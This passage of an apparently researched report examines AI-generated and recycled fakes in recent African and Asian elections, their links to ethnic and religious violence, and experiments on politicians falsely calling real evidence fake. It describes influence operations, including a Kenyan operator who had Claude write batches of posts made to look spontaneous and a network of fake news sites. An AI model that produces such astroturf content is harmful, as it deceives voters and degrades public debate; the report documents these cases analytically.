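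Complaints are a poor way to find convincing fakes because people report what they already suspect. The 250 complaints also covered any other content that users found objectionable, so the 3 percent figure shows only that AI content was a small part of what worried people. TikTok removed the original Trump video, which made it harder to study.

### Tanzania, 2025

Tanzania's election on October 29, 2025 was far more violent, and security forces committed most of the killings that investigators have documented. Amnesty International (2025) found that security forces fired live ammunition and tear gas directly at people who posed no imminent threat.

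False stories had been circulating for months. JamiiCheck, a Tanzanian fact-checking platform, investigated 192 claims between January and June and found 128 false and 42 misleading, according to The Chanzo's *Digital Falsehoods Threaten Integrity of Tanzania's Upcoming General Election* (2025). Of the 192, 121 concerned the election and 101 targeted opposition parties. The figures do not separate AI content from the rest, and they end months before the vote, so they do not cover the days of the killing.

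The AI clip most clearly related to the unrest showed a policeman setting fire to a campaign poster of President Samia Suluhu Hassan. Its caption on X said even the officers were tired of the ruling party. According to Africa Check's *AI-Generated Video Falsely Shows Tanzanian Officer 'Burning' President Hassan's Poster*, someone animated a Reuters photograph of an officer walking past a vandalized poster at a border crossing. In the clip, the officer holds flames in his bare hands, his holster turns into something like a mobile phone, and the president's parted lips close.

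A protester who thinks the police are changing sides will expect less danger in the street, which lowers what Granovetter calls the threshold for joining in. But the clip can't have started the unrest, because Reuters took the photograph on October 30, the day after the protests began. The clip also had nothing to do with ethnicity, and its first viewers were probably mostly outside Tanzania because the government had cut off the internet.

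A second AI-generated item, a video, appeared after November 21, when CNN broadcast an investigation of the killings by its Kenyan correspondent, Larry Madowo. In it, Hassan appeared to praise Madowo and offer him her daughter in marriage. Africa Check noticed that she seemed to be speaking at the United Nations, an unlikely place for such a remark, and found the original speech from September 2021, over which someone had laid AI-generated audio. The video looks more like satire than an attempt to provoke anyone.

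Most of the false pictures from those weeks were recycled. Fact-checkers could identify each of the following without any AI detection software.

| What it supposedly showed | What it was | What gave it away | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A protester in Dar es Salaam kicking a tear gas canister near a Tanzanian flag | A news agency photograph from Nairobi, June 2024, with the Kenyan flag changed | The original photograph, which also includes a restaurant sign missing from the copy | Africa Check |
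| Protesters marching in Tanzania | A protest in Nakuru, Kenya, June 2024 | A 2024 TikTok post and the sign of a Kenyan driving school | Africa Check |
| Protesters cooperating calmly with police | A march in South Africa after a child's death | Copies posted two days before Tanzania voted | Africa Check |
| Protesters storming an airport | Mourners of President John Magufuli, March 2021 | Copies from 2021 | Dubawa |

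The altered photograph from Nairobi also misled journalists at The Star, a Kenyan newspaper, which published it on election day as a picture from Dar es Salaam. During the blackout there were few genuine images to compare it with, but some people did get footage out. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR, 2026) collected and verified videos of the crackdown from X, Telegram, Facebook, Instagram and news outlets. These real images were far more important than any of the fakes, and the government dismissed much of the reporting on them.

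Some of the fakes supported the government. *Suluhu, Power and Post-Election Propaganda*, by the Kenyan fact-checking project Piga Firimbi, describes about 30 hashtags and keywords used between November 20 and December 5 to blame protesters for the violence or call reports of the killings false. One hashtag attacking CNN appeared in about 3,200 posts, of which only 105 were original and the rest were reposts and replies. The accounts used an AI-generated image of Madowo with Tanzanian activists and a photograph presented as destruction by protesters that actually showed an accidental fire in Uganda in 2020.

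An influencer who works on such campaigns told Piga Firimbi's colleagues that somebody adds the influencers to a WhatsApp group, sends them hashtags, text and pictures, and tells them when to post. Political work can pay 1,000 to 1,500 Kenyan shillings, roughly $8 to $12, and many who accept it are university students who need the money. Several of the accounts attacking Tanzanian activists were in Kenya and had also promoted Kenya's government. Piga Firimbi suspects that the Tanzanian state paid for the campaign, mainly because the posts closely matched what officials were saying. The influencer did not know where the hashtags came from.

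### Uganda, January 2026

In mid-2025, a video circulated in which Uganda's first lady, Janet Museveni, appeared to urge people not to vote for her husband. According to Gore (2026), in *How AI-Driven Misinformation Threatens Uganda's 2026 Elections*, fact-checkers identified it as a deepfake only after people had begun to discuss it online. In another video, President Yoweri Museveni appeared to plead with Ugandans to vote for him one last time. Africa Check concluded that the audio was AI-generated. Neither video had any obvious ethnic content.

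Pictures of rallies were a more ordinary problem. Some supposedly showed huge crowds for one candidate, and others empty venues for a rival. Gore reports that some of these pictures were old, some altered and some AI-generated, but gives no numbers. People in towns can often compare a picture with live coverage, while people in rural areas depend more on videos, voice notes and images forwarded by trusted contacts. A political reporter in Kampala said that checking a recording could take hours, by which time it had already spread.

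Fake images of crowds may matter more after the vote than before it, because voters who have seen pictures of their candidate filling every stadium will find it harder to believe that he lost. This may have happened in Uganda, but the opposition had other grounds for alleging fraud, and nobody has measured the images' effect.

The rumor about Wine and the helicopter involved no AI, since it began as a written post from his own party. Neither side blames a fake recording for the killings in Butambala. Both the rumor and the killings came during the internet shutdown, when it was difficult to circulate any video.

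### Ethiopia, June 2026

There seems to be no well-documented deepfake that mattered in Ethiopia's June 2026 election. One reason is that the ruling Prosperity Party had so little competition that it had less need of a fake to win votes. *Ethiopia's 2026 Elections* (2026), published by ACCORD, a South African institute that works on conflict, reports that the party won 438 of the 486 seats with declared results. Other parties and independents won the remaining 48, nearly all in places where the ruling party had chosen not to run.

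The lack of examples doesn't mean Ethiopia is safe. It has had wars along ethnic lines since its 2020 election was postponed, though a false report of an attack there would be more likely to feed an existing conflict than to start a dispute over ballots. There may also be few examples because few people can look for them, so we can learn little from the Ethiopian election either way.

### Kenya before 2027

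Kenyans vote in August 2027, and fake political videos are already circulating. In one, the interior minister, Kipchumba Murkomen, appears to call himself a failure, say he only wanted expensive watches and belts, and resign. In another, David Mugonyi, who heads the communications regulator, appears to call himself an enemy of the press and defend the shutdown of live coverage during protests on June 25, 2025. The Eastleigh Voice's *How artificial intelligence deepfakes, disinformation could shape Kenya's 2027 elections* reports that both videos were AI-generated and spread widely, but doesn't explain how anyone established that they were AI-generated or who made them.

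Neither video mentions an ethnic group, and no violence is known to have followed. The resignation seems meant as a joke. But impersonating the minister in charge of internal security on election night would be dangerous. A fake video of him announcing that police were withdrawing from a town, or that one community had attacked another, would have the authority that the earlier evidence suggests matters most.

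The AI images from Kenya's protests in June and July 2024 had a clearer political purpose. Young Kenyans were demonstrating against a tax bill, and a network of X accounts posted pictures of protesters waving Russian flags and of same-sex couples kissing at protests. The posts claimed that Russia and two politicians, the former president Uhuru Kenyatta and the deputy president Rigathi Gachagua, were using the protests for their own ends. *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024), by the American research group DFRLab, judged that the images were probably synthetic because different accounts had posted very similar images, which suggested similar prompts.

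More than 40 of the accounts were new, and seven had posted the same text within three minutes. DFRLab linked at least 29 accounts to the marketing firm Twiva, which did not respond to its questions. The same accounts had advertised a supermarket chain and a brand of flour. Their hashtags usually lasted about two days and attracted far less engagement than the protesters' hashtags. Kenyatta and Gachagua are both Kikuyu, so blaming them for the unrest could be heard as blaming their community, but DFRLab found no posts that blamed the Kikuyu as a group. A year later, during the protests of June 2025, DW found an AI video that included a real photograph, and a 2016 picture of police violence that people were sharing as new.

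By 2026, one person could do some of this network's work. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a Kenyan operator who gave topics, talking points and hashtags to Anthropic's AI model, Claude, and received posts in batches of 50. The operator told Claude to make them look like spontaneous comments. Some posts praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others said the opposition alliance was collapsing and attacked Gachagua and Kenyatta. The operator used the same method to advertise shops.

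Anthropic found the account after a tip from OpenAI and banned it. The company thought the campaign might have been aligned with the ruling coalition but found no evidence that the government was involved. It gave the operation the lowest rating on its scale for influence campaigns, because the posts stayed among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform and reached no real people. AI made the posts easy to write but did not help them reach readers, as Kapoor and Narayanan would have expected. Anthropic can see only what people do with its own model, so a more successful campaign may be using another one.

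### Governments and their admirers

After Captain Ibrahim Traoré took power in Burkina Faso in September 2022, videos of supposed pan-Africanists urging people to support the new military government appeared on Facebook and then in WhatsApp groups. Allen and Nehring report that the speakers were stock avatars from Synthesia, a company whose software businesses use for training videos. Mispronounced words and visual distortions revealed that the speakers were artificial. Some investigators suspected that Russia's Wagner mercenaries were behind the videos, but nobody established a link.

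Traoré's online following has since grown much larger. ISS Africa's *Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power* describes hundreds of fake clips in which pop stars and Trump praise him or enormous crowds cheer him. Most of the posts glorifying him come from outside Burkina Faso, so many of the people who make and share them may simply be admirers abroad. The title's claim goes further than the evidence. Traoré commands an army, has banned political parties and has abolished the electoral commission, and ISS Africa does not show that the clips add much to his hold on power.

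The evidence is better for Rwanda. Researchers at Clemson University in the United States found a network of X accounts supporting President Paul Kagame that used ChatGPT to write many versions of the same praise for the government, apparently to drown out critics. The researchers could tell because the operators had accidentally posted some of their instructions to ChatGPT along with the answers. The network also posted edited and synthetic images that portrayed Félix Tshisekedi, president of the neighboring Democratic Republic of the Congo, as complicit in the war in his country's east. Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, also use AI propaganda.

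Similar content has supported the other side of the Congolese conflict. Anthropic found one operator running about 70 fake news sites, with invented journalists and more than 250 fake accounts to comment on the articles. The sites published 318 articles about the Congo, most of them supporting its government against Rwanda. On September 11, 2025, they published almost identical articles on the conflict within three minutes of one another. Anthropic suspected that paying customers were behind the operation but found no evidence that any government directed it.

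The propaganda about eastern Congo may carry the greatest ethnic risk of any in this section, because hostility there between Congolese Tutsi and their neighbors is linked to the dispute between the two states. But the war began long before anyone had these tools, and the fighting continues with or without the articles. It would be very hard to show that a particular post had led to an attack.

### How many were synthetic, and who made them

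In South Africa, seven of 250 complaints involved AI-generated content, which is the only usable African figure for AI's share. The Tanzanian examples include three synthetic items and five recycled ones, but these are just the cases that fact-checkers chose to write about. Allen and Nehring reviewed more than 100 cases from Europe and Africa and concluded that cheapfakes were still the main form of visual disinformation in Africa. They thought this was partly because deepfakes took more money and effort, but that reason has weakened as the tools have become cheaper and easier to use.

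In most of these cases, nobody knows who made the fake. The available evidence usually points to people inside the country, such as Obi's followers in Nigeria and influencers for hire in Kenya and Tanzania. Allen and Nehring list political parties and their campaigns, criminals, and ordinary users as the main spreaders in Africa. Criminals use deepfakes more often than politicians do, mainly for fraud. In South Africa, they used a deepfake of a well-known television presenter to sell a fake investment.

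There is less evidence of foreign governments using AI in these elections. Allen and Nehring had not found Russia or China using AI in their African campaigns, but warned that this might only mean few people were looking. Anthropic has since found a post by Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, that matched Claude's text exactly. The match shows that Russian state media use AI to write for African readers, but not that they made deepfakes or interfered in a particular election.

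Allen and Nehring also found no African election that a synthetic fake had decided. AI did affect the 2024 result in Mauritius, but through the prime minister's claim that genuine recordings were fake. Allen and Nehring collected published cases, so they were more likely to find a well-known deepfake than a local one. Election results are also the wrong measure of violence, since a rumor can get people killed in one district without changing who wins the presidency.

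### What fact-checkers cannot see

Almost all of these examples come from public posts on X, TikTok and Facebook. Dubawa reports that 95 percent of Nigerians who are online use WhatsApp, where only a group's members can read its messages. Fact-checkers learn about a WhatsApp message when someone sends it to them, as the woman from Yelwata did, or when it appears on a public platform. By then it may have been circulating for days. Messages in languages with fewer speakers are even less likely to reach fact-checkers.

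Researchers in Africa also have less access to public platforms than those in Europe. Allen and Nehring point out that European Union law requires social media companies to give researchers data, and that African researchers have no similar right. Detection software doesn't solve this problem, because it sometimes mistakes real recordings for fakes and fakes for real recordings. So when a fact-checking organization reports few deepfakes, there may have been few, or it may have lacked access to the places where they circulated.

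A large massacre set off by a deepfake is less likely to have gone unnoticed. After Kenya's violence in 2007-08, investigators, journalists and survivors recalled the text messages and radio programs, even though hardly anyone had kept the recordings. If a fake voice note had sent a crowd to burn a village in Nigeria or Uganda, somebody would probably have told a reporter or a court. But this argument doesn't cover a beating, a single murder or a family driven from its home, and people often don't know that a recording they heard was synthetic.

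Even people who know about election misinformation may pass on the most dangerous kind, which concerns people's safety. Finlay and colleagues chose media students because they were better trained than most people to check news, and the more advanced students were more careful about what they shared. But many would still forward an unconfirmed election claim if it concerned the safety of their family or friends. Finlay and colleagues add that false stories may do the most harm once they spread by word of mouth, and that hardly anyone has studied this.

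## What has AI-generated content done in recent Asian elections?

Campaigns in South Asia have used generative AI on a larger scale than those in Africa, but nobody seems to have traced a killing to it in either region. Religion divides many South Asian electorates as much as ethnicity does, parties reach voters through dense networks of WhatsApp groups, and some politicians openly use synthetic versions of themselves. There is also unusually direct evidence from South Asia of revenge attacks following a false picture, though the picture was a cheapfake rather than AI-generated.

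### The photograph in Manipur

In the Indian state of Manipur, the Meitei majority lives mainly in the valley around the capital, Imphal, and the Kuki are among the tribes in the surrounding hills. On May 3, 2023, the hill tribes protested against a court order that opened the way for the Meitei to claim tribal status and its benefits. Fighting broke out the same day. People began sharing a photograph of a young woman's body wrapped in plastic, claiming she was a Meitei nurse whom Kuki men had raped and murdered in the hill district of Churachandpur.

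*No, Photo Does Not Show Body Of Meitei Woman Raped By Kukis* (Das, 2023) identified the woman in the photo as Aayushi Chaudhary, whose parents had killed her in Delhi the previous November. According to NewsClick, Manipur's police chief said there had been no rapes of Meitei women in Churachandpur, and the father of the supposed victim told a local television channel that his daughter was safe.

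On May 4, a mob of several hundred Meitei men attacked Kuki residents of the village of B Phainom. Himal Southasian reports that they stripped and paraded three women and killed the father and brother of one of the women. One survivor said the attackers called it "revenge for the Churachandpur case", according to The Quint. Logically Facts reports that another mob attacked a 22-year-old Kuki nursing student in Imphal, and that she heard a woman urging the men to rape, kill and burn her for what her people had done to Meitei women. Security officials said a series of sexual attacks took place after the picture circulated in the valley, according to OrissaPOST's *Rumours, fake news major menace fuelling violence in Manipur* (2023).

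The fighting was already under way, so the photograph cannot have started it. But two survivors of separate attacks heard the attackers mention what sounds like the same false story, so the story probably influenced whom the mobs chose and what they did to them. It may also have been an excuse for men who would have attacked anyway. Neither account shows that the attackers had seen the photograph, since they could have heard the story by word of mouth.

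The timing is also uncertain. ThePrint's *No one wants to talk about rapes in Manipur* says the photograph was released "just days after" the clashes began, which would be too late to have influenced the assaults of May 4. BBC's *Manipur* reports that it was already circulating when the authorities extended their internet restrictions to all services, probably on May 4, and that people in Churachandpur had shared it on WhatsApp. If the BBC is right, the photograph could have reached the mobs before the assaults. Das's fact-check appeared on May 6.

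An AI image made to fit the story would have been harder to trace than Chaudhary's photograph, though the nurse's father could still have gone on television to deny the story. But even with a traceable photograph, the correction came two days after the attacks, so an AI image would have made little difference.

The video of the B Phainom attack did not surface until July 19. In January 2026, after another survivor of the May 2023 sexual violence had died, Amnesty International's *India* (2026) still criticized the state for failing to bring the attackers to justice.

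### Bangladesh in 2024

In January 2024, Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, held an election after a bitter struggle with the main opposition, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP). Pro-government outlets and influencers promoted AI-generated content before the vote, according to a press report quoted by Election Law Blog. In one clip, an AI-generated news anchor attacked the United States. A deepfake showed an opposition leader seeming to waver in supporting Gazans, which could ruin a politician in a Muslim-majority country. The deepfake used religion against a politician rather than a minority, and no violence is known to have followed it.

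In August, a student-led uprising drove Hasina into exile in India. Crowds overran police stations, and attackers looted and burned Hindu homes, shops and temples in many districts. About a tenth of Bangladeshis belong to religious minorities, mostly Hindu, and Hindus are seen as supporters of Hasina's party, the Awami League. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, heard that 3,000 to 4,000 Hindus from one area had fled toward the Indian border. Bangladesh's intelligence service gave OHCHR details of 37 violent attacks on minorities between August 5 and 15.

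At the same time, people were sharing false evidence of such attacks. *From ‘Hindu Persecution’ to ‘Muslim Eradication’* (2026), by the Bangladeshi fact-checking organization Rumor Scanner, examined 50 X accounts that portrayed the turmoil as religious persecution between August 5 and 13. About 72 percent said they were based in India. Four in five used video, and nearly 30 percent of the videos were older than the uprising. The others showed real incidents from those days with misleading descriptions. None of this required AI. One user claimed that militants had killed more than 10,000 Hindus, although fact-checkers had found no deaths from religious attacks.

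That correction was right about the scale but became outdated. On August 5, a group led by clerics attacked Ahmadis, a Muslim minority, in the northern district of Panchagarh. OHCHR documented the case of a 16-year-old boy who later died of severe injuries from the attack.

Much of the argument is about motive. The police examined 1,769 attacks and acts of vandalism that a minority-rights council had reported between August 4 and 20. They classed 1,234 as political and 20 as communal, meaning motivated by religious hostility, and dismissed 161 as false claims. But an attack can be both political and communal, as when a crowd burns a man's shop because he is Hindu and they assume he votes for the Awami League. OHCHR found that motives often overlapped, and that some people were also pursuing revenge or a land dispute. A temple attack on August 7 turned out to be over land ownership.

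OHCHR also found that false information had made several incidents harder to understand. In the Chittagong Hill Tracts, a region of southeastern Bangladesh where indigenous peoples and Bengali settlers compete for land, a false story spread that a Bengali student had lost a university place to an indigenous student, when both had been admitted. OHCHR concluded that such stories had encouraged hate speech and intimidation by Bengali groups, but did not say that this one had caused a particular attack.

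### Bangladesh's 2026 election

The authorities banned the Awami League from taking part in the first national election after the uprising, held on February 12, 2026. The BNP's main rival was Jamaat-e-Islami, the largest Islamist party. The previous December, gunmen had fatally shot Osman Hadi, a prominent figure in the movement behind the uprising. On December 18, mobs attacked the offices of the newspapers The Daily Star and Prothom Alo. Social media users had been calling the papers "Indian agents" for months and urging people to burn their offices, according to Amnesty International's *Bangladesh* (2026).

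On the same night, a crowd in Mymensingh district accused Dipu Chandra Das, a 28-year-old Hindu garment worker, of blasphemy, beat him to death, tied his body to a tree and set it on fire. The Rapid Action Battalion, an elite police unit, found no clear evidence of blasphemy and alleged that a factory manager handed Das to the crowd instead of calling the police, according to News On AIR's *No Evidence of Blasphemy in Mymensingh Lynching, Says Bangladesh RAB* (2025). In Prothom Alo's *Dipu Das forced to resign and handed over to enraged mob* (2025), a factory representative says that workers demanded Das's dismissal while a crowd gathered outside, and that managers tried to save him. The accusation may have spread entirely by word of mouth among coworkers.

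Six days later, Kuldeep Meena, who lives in the Indian state of Rajasthan, posted a video he had made with AI. It showed him in front of burning shops, saying he was in Bangladesh and that "they" would kill him as they had killed Das. X users reposted it as a plea from a Bangladeshi Hindu. Meena admitted to Alt News that he had used AI, and said he was spreading the voice of people in Bangladesh. The video was false, but it referred to a real murder, and a Hindu in Bangladesh would have had reason to fear another.

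During the campaign, other people used AI to invent Hindu voters. Abrar and Islam counted more than 800 AI-generated videos on three platforms in the first 15 days of January (*Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules*). About 60 percent of those on Facebook and all 50 of those on TikTok had no AI label. Other examples appear in The Daily Star's *They look like voters. They’re AI*, AFP's report in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, *'Flood' of disinformation ahead of Bangladesh election* (2026), and Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026).

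| Content | Evidence of AI | Known spread | Religious or political angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man presented as a Hindu voter says "we Hindus" will vote for Jamaat | Inconsistent wrinkles, distorted fingers and poor lip-sync (The Daily Star) | More than 1.6 million views | Hindus as a bloc behind an Islamist party |
| A Hindu woman says that Hindus must vote for Jamaat or face exile in India | AFP's fact-checkers judged it computer-generated (The Star) | No figure for this clip | Islamists as a threat to Hindus |
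| A Hindu woman tells people to greet BNP canvassers with brooms | Abrar and Islam identified her as an AI character | No figure for this clip | Hindus against the BNP |
| A student leader, Shadik Kayem, has tea with the man accused of shooting Hadi | The fact-checking group FactWatch judged it AI-generated (Global Voices) | Widely shared from December 14 | Blame for a political murder |

No attack is known to have followed any of these. The clips of invented Hindus supporting Jamaat seem intended to win votes by making the party look acceptable to minorities. They could still be dangerous after a close result, because the losing side's supporters might blame Hindus for the loss.

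Others faked the same threats without AI. Raso describes a forged news graphic that falsely quoted Jamaat's leader as saying Hindus must vote for his party or go to India, and another that falsely quoted a leader of the BNP's student wing threatening to kill Hindus in their homes. More than half of the false election claims in Raso's data were graphics like these, which imitate a newspaper's layout and logo.

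False claims about Bangladesh's election peaked in the 48 hours before the vote, when the law forbids campaigning. Fact-checkers recorded 95 in those two days, compared with 11 or 12 a day during the campaign. Raso emphasizes that only 11 AI items appeared in that period, but that is five or six a day, more than twice the average for the whole election, so AI content rose too. Global Voices called the election the country's first "AI-saturated" one, which is hard to reconcile with AI's share of about 12 percent.

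In Bangladesh, the European Union's election observers monitored about 900 Facebook pages and nearly 300 TikTok accounts. In their final report, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), they count 173 AI-generated videos with 23 million views. More than half of the videos promoted Jamaat, which lost heavily. Awami League supporters urging a boycott got about 183 million views on TikTok.

The observers' most worrying finding, which did not concern AI, was a set of more than 100 Facebook groups called "Protect Our Sisters" that were active in nearly every district and posted identical content. Ninety-six percent of the groups' posts spread invented stories about Hindu and Christian men as sexual predators, with calls for "retaliation". The groups also published personal details, and Facebook did not take them down. Attackers in Manipur had acted on the same kind of accusation. The observers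 don't report any attack that followed from these groups, but a local group naming a local man resembles the start of earlier violence much more than a viral video of an invented voter does.

After the vote, footage again appeared with false captions. An old video shared on X on February 14 was falsely said to show Jamaat supporters attacking Hindus in revenge for the party's defeat. It had more than 36,000 views, according to Arpa's *Old video falsely claims post-election attack on Bangladeshi Hindus by Jamaat*. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, an American research group, told AFP that it had tracked more than 700,000 posts made on X between August 2024 and January 2026 that alleged a "Hindu genocide", over 90 percent of them from India. AFP found no evidence that India's government had organized them.

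Hindus in Bangladesh had real reasons to be afraid, even though some online posts were false. Police counted 645 incidents involving minorities in 2025, but classed only about 77 (12 percent) as sectarian. A month before the election, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the government to uphold the constitution's protections for minorities. Anyone who dismisses every alarming post as Indian disinformation will therefore sometimes dismiss a real victim, and fake posts make that mistake easier.

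### Reprisals across a border

In May 2026, Bangladeshi accounts spread similar claims about India. The Hindu-nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had just won the state election in West Bengal, which borders Bangladesh, and violence followed. The accounts claimed that Hindu extremists had killed 487 Muslims in 72 hours. Rumor Scanner reports that at least 13 people died between May 4 and 13, one of them Muslim.

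Some of the false posts used AI-generated images, but the most alarming item was a real video. *How a deleted Facebook video resurfaced to stoke cross-border religious hate* (Islam, 2026) traces the video, in which a Bangladeshi man threatened to attack Hindus in Bangladesh if India persecuted Muslims. Facebook had removed the original in April. It reappeared on May 5, the day after the election results, when nine accounts posted it with the same words, promising that killings of Muslims in India would lead to killings of Hindus in Bangladesh. A page called Hindus News also helped spread the threat by sharing the video as a warning, and its post drew more than 7,000 reactions, against about 500 for a copy that endorsed the threat.

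Islam found no attack that the video had caused. The man who made it told Islam's colleagues that he could not tolerate injustice, and his page was earning money from Facebook. A false death toll from India would have given viewers who agreed with him a reason to carry out the threat.

### Pakistan: a voice used with permission

Before Pakistan's election on February 8, 2024, former prime minister Imran Khan was in prison and his party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), could not hold rallies. In December 2023, PTI held an online rally where an AI-generated version of Khan's voice urged supporters to turn out, which let him campaign from prison. The recording had more than 1.4 million views on YouTube, according to Reuters' *Pakistan's jailed Imran Khan uses AI-crafted speech to lure votes*. It did not hide its origin, as Global Voices (2024) notes that it carried a disclaimer about the use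 of AI.

Others then used the same technique against PTI. Just before the vote, a recording circulated on X in which Khan seemed to announce a boycott. Gandhi (2024), in *AI Voice Clone Of Imran Khan Falsely Claims He Is Boycotting Polls*, concluded that it was made with a voice-cloning tool, while Soch Fact Check (2024) rated it only "likely AI-generated" and cited the party's denial. VOA's *Deepfakes, Internet Access Cuts Make Election Coverage Hard, Journalists Say* (2024) also reported fake videos of PTI-backed candidates announcing boycotts. People who had already heard Khan speak through AI may have found the recording easier to believe, though nobody seems to have tested this.

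The boycott fakes had no ethnic or religious content, and no known violence is linked to them. AFP reported in The Express Tribune's *Fractious poll fertile ground for disinformation* (2024) that false boycott claims circulated about both PTI and its main rival. The fakes were evidently meant to keep people at home on polling day, which would tend to leave fewer people in the streets.

The authorized voice may have posed a greater risk after the vote than before it. On February 9, while the count was late and no winner was clear, PTI posted a video in which the AI voice declared victory "with a two-thirds majority", Fortune (2024) reported. The official results gave PTI-backed candidates more seats than any other group, but only about a third of those contested. The party said officials had rigged the count. The speech was legitimate and openly synthetic, but it contained a disputed claim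 about the result at the time when such claims are most dangerous. An AI label would not have helped viewers judge whether the claim was true.

### India: lawful fakes and private networks

India's parties were among the most enthusiastic legal users of AI in the 2024 general election (April 19 to June 1). They sent voters personalized WhatsApp messages and used AI to translate speeches, according to the German think tank DGAP. DGAP also presents a study that found 62 AI-related cases in 1,536 news articles. The parties are estimated to have spent more than $50 million on AI campaign material. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs a small company that makes such material, told Tech Policy Press that a face swap used to take seven days but now took under three minutes and cost less than $5.

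Relatively little AI content seems to have spread virally, though. Researchers collected WhatsApp messages from 500 mobile internet users in the state of Uttar Pradesh and checked by hand all 1,858 that WhatsApp had marked "forwarded many times", a label for messages that have passed through a chain of at least five forwards. Only 1 percent, or about 19 messages, contained AI content, and a Google-backed fact-checking project put AI's share of its stories at 2 percent, according to Tech Policy Press. Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse* also found very little AI content among more than 2,000 viral items from over 1,000 rural groups. The AI content included propaganda, erotic videos and inspirational messages.

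These are the best measurements of private messaging in any of the elections discussed here, and nothing comparable exists for Africa. They have two limits as evidence about the risk of violence. The researchers started with content that looked machine-made, so they could have missed a convincing fake. Also, a rumor about a neighboring village might reach everyone who could act on it after being forwarded two or three times, too few to get the "forwarded many times" label.

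The networks that could carry such a rumor already exist. In the small Himalayan town of Mandi, Rest of World and Princeton researchers found five BJP WhatsApp "communities", which let administrators send one message to many groups at once. The five contained more than 142 groups, of which the reporters managed to join 18. Nemani and Garimella studied WhatsApp data from about 100 places during the election and write that much political content circulates as posters, memes and short clips, which software that reads only text would miss.

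Outside the campaign, AI has made anti-Muslim propaganda easier to illustrate. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2025) documented people making hateful pictures of Muslims with image generators and spreading them on Indian social media. A cartoonish picture of this kind contains no claim that a fact-checker could refute, and neither did the text messages that urged Kenyans to "exterminate" their neighbors.

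### Indonesia and Myanmar

Campaigners in Indonesia's presidential election of February 14, 2024 used AI in both cheerful and deceptive ways. Supporters of the winner, Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, promoted him as a chubby cartoon character made with an image generator. A politician from Golkar, a party that backed him, posted a deepfake of the former dictator Suharto urging people to vote for Golkar's candidates. Suharto had died in 2008, so probably few viewers mistook it for a new recording.

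A clip with a clearer ethnic angle had appeared in October 2023, in which President Joko Widodo seemed to give a speech in fluent Mandarin. The communications ministry called the video false, and the footage came from a 2015 appearance in the United States. Opponents had spread rumors for years that Widodo was secretly Chinese, and in 1998 mobs had attacked Chinese Indonesians in Jakarta and other cities. The video revived the rumors about Widodo, but it did not accuse Chinese Indonesians of planning an attack, and it is not known to have led to violence against them.

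Myanmar's military held an election in stages between December 2025 and January 2026, nearly five years after its coup. Well-documented deepfakes from the election are hard to find, and the army had more direct ways to influence the vote. Voting took place in only 263 of 330 townships and excluded many displaced people and minorities, including the Rohingya. Credible sources verified that air attacks killed 170 civilians during the voting period, according to UN Geneva's *Myanmar military controlled ballot exacerbates violence and social division* (2026). The human rights federation FIDH lists disinformation, threats and coercion among the means used to make people vote.

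A deepfake in Myanmar might also go unrecorded. Human Rights Myanmar's *The impact of digital platforms on Myanmar’s media* reports that 69 percent of media outlets said threats against them had worsened as the vote approached, and that platforms had deleted some of their reporting. The military arrested 404 people under its election law, including some for minor online activity. One person received a 49-year sentence for posting material against the election.

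## Can leaders escape blame by calling real evidence fake?

Myanmar's military jailed people for writing unwelcome posts. A government can also leave evidence in circulation and claim it is fake. In 2019, the American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit of falsely calling true evidence fake. They argued that this benefit would grow as people learned about deepfakes, because anyone who knows how easily videos can be faked has a reason to doubt a genuine one. Public warnings about AI could therefore help a politician dismiss real footage of wrongdoing.

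Experiments with Americans suggest that leaders who call real evidence fake win some support when the evidence is a written report, but seldom when it is video. In Sudan and Tanzania, many people who argued online about official claims of fakery rejected them. Tanzania's leaders have still largely escaped blame, for reasons mostly unrelated to whether people believed them.

### Two ways to cast doubt

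In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) propose two ways a false denial could work. A politician can sow uncertainty by suggesting that nobody knows what is real any more. After police violence during Catalonia's 2017 independence referendum, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said he had seen "fake photos" dating from 2012 and asked people to be patient. A politician can also rally supporters by blaming an enemy. Jim Fouts, an American mayor recorded insulting women and Black people, said his opponents were releasing "phony" recordings to spoil a ceremony for Martin Luther King Jr.

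Schiff and colleagues expected uncertainty to work best on people without strong party loyalties, and rallying to work best on committed supporters, who want a reason to keep supporting someone after a scandal.

### The American experiments

Between February 2021 and November 2022, they tested both strategies in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant read or watched a real story about one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, who had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. The videos lasted about ten seconds, and the written versions were transcripts of them.

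In most of the experiments, some participants then saw no reply from the politician, while others read one the researchers wrote. The reply dismissed the story as misinformation or, if participants had seen a video, as a deepfake. One version added that nobody can know what's true these days, and the other added that the politician's opponents would say anything. Participants rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the four ratings into one score.

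After a written story, the uncertainty reply raised support by 0.19 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.24 when the researchers repeated it. The rallying reply raised it by 0.15 and 0.21. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers differ. Schiff and colleagues count an effect of 0.2 as medium-sized, though psychologists usually call it small. In the first experiment, about 44 percent of participants opposed the politician who stayed silent, compared with 32 to 34 percent who opposed the one who lied.

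Video was much harder to deny. The uncertainty reply failed both times, and the rallying reply failed in 2021 but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022. Schiff and colleagues can't say why the later result differed. By then only 8 percent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22 percent, which would fit Chesney and Citron's prediction that denials become more believable as people learn about deepfakes. The experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when party feeling ran high. Under either explanation, denying a real video could work in a disputed election today, when most voters know about deepfakes and party feeling is strong.

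Part of the gap between text and video may come from the wording of the denials, since a person could deny a written report by saying it was wrong but had to claim that someone had forged a video.

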